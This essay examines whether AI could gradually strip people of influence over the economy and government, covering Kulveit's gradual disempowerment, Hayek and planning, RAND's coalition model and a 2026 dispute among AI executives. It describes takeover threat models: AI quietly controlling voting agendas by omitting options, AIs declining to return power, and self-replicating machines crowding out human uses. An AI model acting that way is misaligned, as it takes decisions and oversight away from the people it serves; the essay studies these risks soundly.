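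Good advice is harder to define for the many personal decisions that have no single right answer. A researcher could still give some people career advice written for someone with different priorities, such as recommending a high-salary job to a person who wants short hours, and see whether they follow it less often than advice written for them. Savings decisions are easier to test. A chatbot could recommend one of two funds that hold the same shares but charge different fees, with both fees clearly shown. People who accept the expensive fund as readily as the cheaper one are following the recommendation without weighing it.

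## An economy that no longer needs human decisions

Someone who lets a chatbot pick their pension fund can still move the money next year, so the fund has a reason to keep them happy. For similar reasons, firms care about customers and workers, and governments care about taxpayers and voters. In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues asked what would happen if AI made people's contributions unnecessary. They described a "gradual disempowerment" in which people would lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power or anyone planning it. They argue that the loss could be permanent, and that it could even lead to extinction because people need a lot of resources to live well and the economy might by then be using those resources for something else.

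### How people could lose their influence

In outline, the argument has six steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need staff and customers, while governments need taxpayers, soldiers and some degree of consent. Observed, although law, custom and conscience also matter, and nobody knows how much each contributes.
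2. AI takes over the work, then more of the buying and deciding. Observed on a small scale and predicted on a large one. Software already orders supermarkets' stock and sets Uber drivers' pay, but AI agents still place very few online orders.
3. Competition punishes organisations that keep people involved. Assumed as a general rule, and observed only in some cases. Removing people's overrides would have raised profits in one of the car-parts experiments and lowered them in the other.
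4. Institutions that need people less feel less pressure to serve them. Predicted. The nearest precedent is the oil state, which can pay its way without taxing its citizens much. Some oil states have ignored their citizens, but Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, has not.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A firm that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it, and AI-written media can make those laws popular. Predicted.
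6. People can't reverse the process, because by then they lack the money, skills and political standing to do so. Predicted, with the least evidence of all.

The argument relies heavily on the claim about competition, which holds only where people cost more than they add. Suppose a retailer pays 20 buyers $80,000 each, or $1.6 million a year, to check its software's orders. If their changes add $2 million to profits before their pay, a rival that dismisses its buyers falls behind. If better software cuts the buyers' contribution to $1 million, dismissing them saves a net $600,000, and a retailer that keeps them has to charge more or earn less. The calculation leaves out any benefit the retailer can't charge for, such as keeping the only large grocery shop on an island stocked.

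A law requiring every retailer to keep its human buyers would remove the competitive disadvantage of employing them, at least among retailers in the same country. A society can therefore choose to keep people involved even when competition makes that costly for a single firm.

Firms without workers could also do without human customers by selling to other firms. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which this reduces human consumption to zero. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from machines that work as intended. Eventually all economic activity consists of AI producing AI.

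Even a small difference in growth would be enough for one kind of machine to outnumber the rest. If 1% of machines increase their numbers by 10% a year while the others only replace themselves, the fast-growing kind will be in the majority after 49 years and make up more than 99% of the total after 100. This result assumes that buyers cannot identify the fast-growing machines, so it is a poor basis for forecasting. But it is a good reason to inspect the machines, because it shows that prices alone might not protect people.

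### Prices, planners and computers

An economy can do without human decisions only if something else works out what to make and who should get it. Economists have argued about whether that is possible since at least 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. He argued that without markets in machines and raw materials, the state would have no prices for comparing the costs of different plans.

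In 1945, Friedrich Hayek argued that the deeper problem for planners was knowledge. Running an economy depends largely on short-lived local facts, such as which ship is half empty or which customer would accept a substitute. No planner has all these facts, but prices let people respond to them without knowing them all. Hayek's example was tin. If a mine floods, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, perhaps from $30 to $36 a kilo. A canning firm that can manage with aluminium switches once tin costs more than $33, while a firm with no substitute keeps buying. The firms can make these decisions without knowing about the flood, and no one else needs to know which of them has a substitute.

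The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could imitate a market by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and cutting the price of anything left over. In an essay published in 1967, he argued that a computer could now solve the economy's equations in less than a second, which made the market look like an old-fashioned calculating device. He conceded that some economic problems would be too complex for any computer.

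Computers can now do much of the arithmetic. Solving a million linear equations in a million unknowns by the standard method takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps, and the largest supercomputers can do more than 10¹⁸ a second. A real economy has more products than that, and its equations aren't all linear. But even a perfect computer would need the right numbers to put into its equations, and Hayek argued that nobody has those numbers. The manager of the canning firm, for example, may not know that $33 is the limit until the price reaches it.

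Chile tried using a computer to help run its nationalised industries in the early 1970s. President Salvador Allende's government hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system called Project Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where a program looked for unusual changes. It warned a factory's managers first and alerted officials above them only if the problem continued. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which lorries were still on the road. A military coup ended the project in September 1973.

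Cybersyn is a poor test of either side's theory. It lasted less than two years, during strikes and severe shortages, and it never replaced prices. Its greatest success came during one of the strikes, when people sent each other messages quickly, with little help from the computer. Beer's design also let a factory's managers try to fix a problem first because they knew the factory best, an idea Hayek could have endorsed.

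### Local knowledge at head office

AI might change this debate because it can collect knowledge that nobody used to write down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) start from Hayek's problem and ask who should make decisions once AI is powerful. Their workshop slides on this work (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025) give the underlying principle that knowledge and decisions should be in the same place. If only the shop manager knows about the school's sports day, the manager should decide how many sandwiches to order.

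AI could move that decision to head office in two ways. It could turn the manager's know-how into data, perhaps by recording the reason for every changed order over several years. It could also process far more information than a human planner could, for example by reading a page of notes from each of 500 shops every morning and noticing that 40 of them are about to order the same scarce product.

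Ownership matters as well as efficiency. Knowledge that exists only in a manager's head leaves when the manager does, so the firm has a reason to pay that manager well and listen to them. Once the knowledge is in the firm's database, the firm can dismiss the manager without losing it. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict could happen this way even if no AI seeks power.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. But many American industries were becoming more concentrated long before recent AI, so the trend may have other causes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power and give people less reason to invest in their own skills. Goldfarb, responding to them in *Artificial intelligence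 and decentralization*, says they are right to highlight the possibility of centralisation.

But an AI that gives head office a view of every shop could also give each shop manager the forecasts and legal advice that only head office used to have. An independent shop with such help might not need to join a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss conditions and choices that could still favour decentralisation. Whether AI centralises decisions may depend largely on who owns the data, which a law or a contract can change.

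Even a very large company differs from a planned economy. It can plan its own warehouses in detail, but it buys and sells at market prices, and it can tell from those prices when its plan is bad. If one company grew to cover most of an industry, it would lose much of that check.

### Wants that people form by choosing

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument concerns knowledge that somebody already has. A planner would also have to know what people want, which people sometimes don't yet know themselves. For example, the shoppers whose purchases GPT-5.2 tried to guess worked out what they wanted by looking at products.

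A want may be predictable before the person has it. Suppose someone takes up music at 40, goes to a shop to buy a guitar, tries a cello and falls in love with it. An AI with records of thousands of similar beginners might have predicted this. Parents and good shop assistants often make such predictions with much less data.

Identifying what a person wants is harder when it depends on how they come to choose. If the cello had been away for repair, the same person might have gone home delighted with a guitar. Before the visit, there was no single preference for an AI to discover. An AI could predict the result of either visit, but even with a better computer, somebody would have to decide which result to treat as the person's preference, and that decision would partly determine what the person ends up wanting.

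Prediction also depends on people still choosing for themselves. When an agent buys the guitar, the sales record shows the agent's guess, and a system that learns from such records may only learn to repeat those guesses. In an economic model from MIT, AI undermines shared knowledge in a similar way. When people learn things for themselves, they also add to what everyone knows. If AI gives them accurate answers, they make less effort to learn, and shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. There can also be a tipping point, because shared knowledge lasts only if people keep adding to it.

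For ordinary shopping, a small share of people who still choose for themselves might supply enough data. If a billion people used shopping agents and one in a hundred still shopped unaided, AI systems could learn from 10 million people. That would be plenty for a common product like toothpaste, but much less helpful for a new kind of product or an unusual taste. People who like choosing may also want different things from people who don't.

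AI therefore weakens Hayek's objection most for routine goods, where wants are stable and past purchases reveal them. These goods make up a large part of any economy, so a planner could coordinate much of it before reaching the harder cases. But an economy planned entirely from past purchases might be slow to discover anything new, even if it were good at supplying what people used to want.

### Counting who can decide

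If people lose influence gradually, they need a way to notice. Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their method uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

Their model looks at decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members make a minimal decisive coalition. The number of possible groups of three is

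$$\binom{5}{3} = \frac{5 \times 4 \times 3}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 10$$

The table shows what happens to these ten groups as AIs take over seats on the committee.

| Human seats | AI seats | All-human groups | Mixed groups | All-AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When five people decide by majority vote, any of ten different groups of three can win. Giving one seat to an AI leaves only four all-human groups of three, although people still hold four of the five seats. With two AI seats, people have a majority but can win without an AI's vote only if all three agree. With three AI seats, people can't win without an AI's vote.

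The AIs may have even more power than these numbers indicate if they vote alike, as two copies of the same model probably would. Suppose each of the three remaining people is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. They will split on three quarters of votes, and the two AIs will decide the result of each one. Two people who always voted together would have the same power, but people rarely agree so consistently.

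Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose agency. In AI enfranchisement, AIs join the groups that decide, as when they get seats on a committee. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part, as when a firm replaces a committee with software and one supervisor. AI agenda control is harder to see because people may keep every seat and vote while an AI shapes the options they vote on.

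Sometimes an AI can control the outcome just by choosing the order of votes. Three councillors have money for a park, a library or a road, and rank them like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Park | Library | Road |
| B | Library | Road | Park |
| C | Road | Park | Library |

A three-member council prefers the park to the library, the library to the road, and the road to the park, each by two votes to one. If the council votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An AI that sets the agenda can therefore choose the result without voting. Leaving an option off the list would be simpler, and the councillors might never learn that it existed.

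Counting votes would not reveal this, since every decisive coalition on the council is still entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that tests of AI systems also measure when those systems shape the options that reach people. They propose minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check their ability to restore human decision-making if necessary.

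In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That alone doesn't prove that people have lost control. A five-person committee that requires unanimity has one minimal coalition, made up of all five people, and a dictatorship has one made up of only the dictator. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also track the size and composition of the coalitions. But counting the humans in a coalition doesn't show which humans have a say. If only people set the rents in a town, every decisive coalition may be human and still include no tenants.

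In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI covers. The trend matters more than any single figure, but a falling override rate may also mean that the software has improved. Boudreaux argues that the loss of human control could become irreversible because AIs might not give power back, people might lack the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated. Yet AI has, if anything, increased Boudreaux's own agency, by making it possible to build apps and simulations that used to be too difficult.

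### Influence without work

People can have influence without being useful to the economy. Pensioners no longer work, but they own property, have legal rights and vote, and politicians are very attentive to them. Perhaps everyone could be in the same position if AI did the work.

There would be enough money to give everyone an income. Suppose a country of 10 million adults has an income of $1 trillion a year, and 90% of it goes to the owners of AI and other capital. Taxing a third of the owners' share would pay every adult $30,000 a year. People would have money to spend, so firms would have a reason to make what people want. Wide ownership of AI companies could also give people an income without the tax.

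Such an arrangement is difficult to get and keep. Workers have often won rights by threatening to strike, which works only if somebody needs their work. Pensioners, too, gained their pensions in economies that depended on workers who expected to retire. People may be able to keep a right to a share of AI's income if they establish it while they still have that leverage. Establishing it will be much harder once AI's owners can ignore them.

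Laws also depend on those who enforce them. A government that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd, while AI soldiers might obey any order. But engineers could build AI that refuses unlawful orders more reliably than people do. Ownership, law and votes can protect people who do no work, as long as the AI systems that carry out decisions obey the law even when their owners don't want them to. Kulveit and colleagues don't show that this is impossible.

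Voters also need some idea of what is going on. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could still have the vote without knowing how to use it. Most voters today don't understand central banking, but they can still judge a government by whether prices are rising. The danger is greater if people also have to rely on AI to tell them about outcomes such as prices.

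Another objection is that organisations change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace at which it transforms society to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations can adapt. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal while people remained in charge.

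Slow change gives people time to respond, but this addresses the fear of a sudden takeover better than the concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the process to be gradual. A firm that replaces one manager a year with AI will still eventually have no human managers. Some organisations are also changing quickly. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September. However, an AI company is unusually willing to use its own product, and a hospital or tax office may take much longer.

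Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and that defending the status quo for its own sake can block real benefits, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their position leaves plenty of room for human decisions, but people would have to use the extra time well.

### The dispute among AI companies

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on what Ball calls the AI industry's "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's claim that people in the industry largely accept a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, and that they see this as inevitable, though not necessarily good. Ball urged the audience to reject the idea and in November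 adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which gives Ball's own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

A week later, the argument became a public dispute about Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should do much less of the driving once the cars are clearly safer.

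The account of employees' views relies on unnamed sources, but Mills also cites public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. Incomes across a whole society would then depend on how well the AI understood people's values. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

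Leaders of rival companies took the opposite side, at least in public. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro reports.

On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

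Amodei's defence rests on a distinction between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. His examples of tasks include driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thinks greater automation is clearly desirable in many such cases. But he says it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses or to prevent AI from developing more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

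The distinction is reasonable, and it reconciles the remarks about safety-critical cases with the denial. Someone can want software to brake a car without wanting it to write the traffic laws. But the distinction is less helpful against gradual disempowerment, because setting a rent, ordering a shop's stock and pricing a taxi ride are all tasks. If software does enough of them, people may lose much of their control over the economy even if no one proposes that AI should govern.

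Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. The criticism has some force, and it applies to Anthropic too, since all these companies sell AI that takes over work and decisions. A company's products are better evidence of how much control people will keep than its chief executive's opinion of free will.

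In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might make a sudden loss of control less likely, but they would do little about decisions that people hand to much weaker systems. Landlords were using RealPage's software years before ChatGPT existed, and the software didn't need to be smarter than they were to influence rents.
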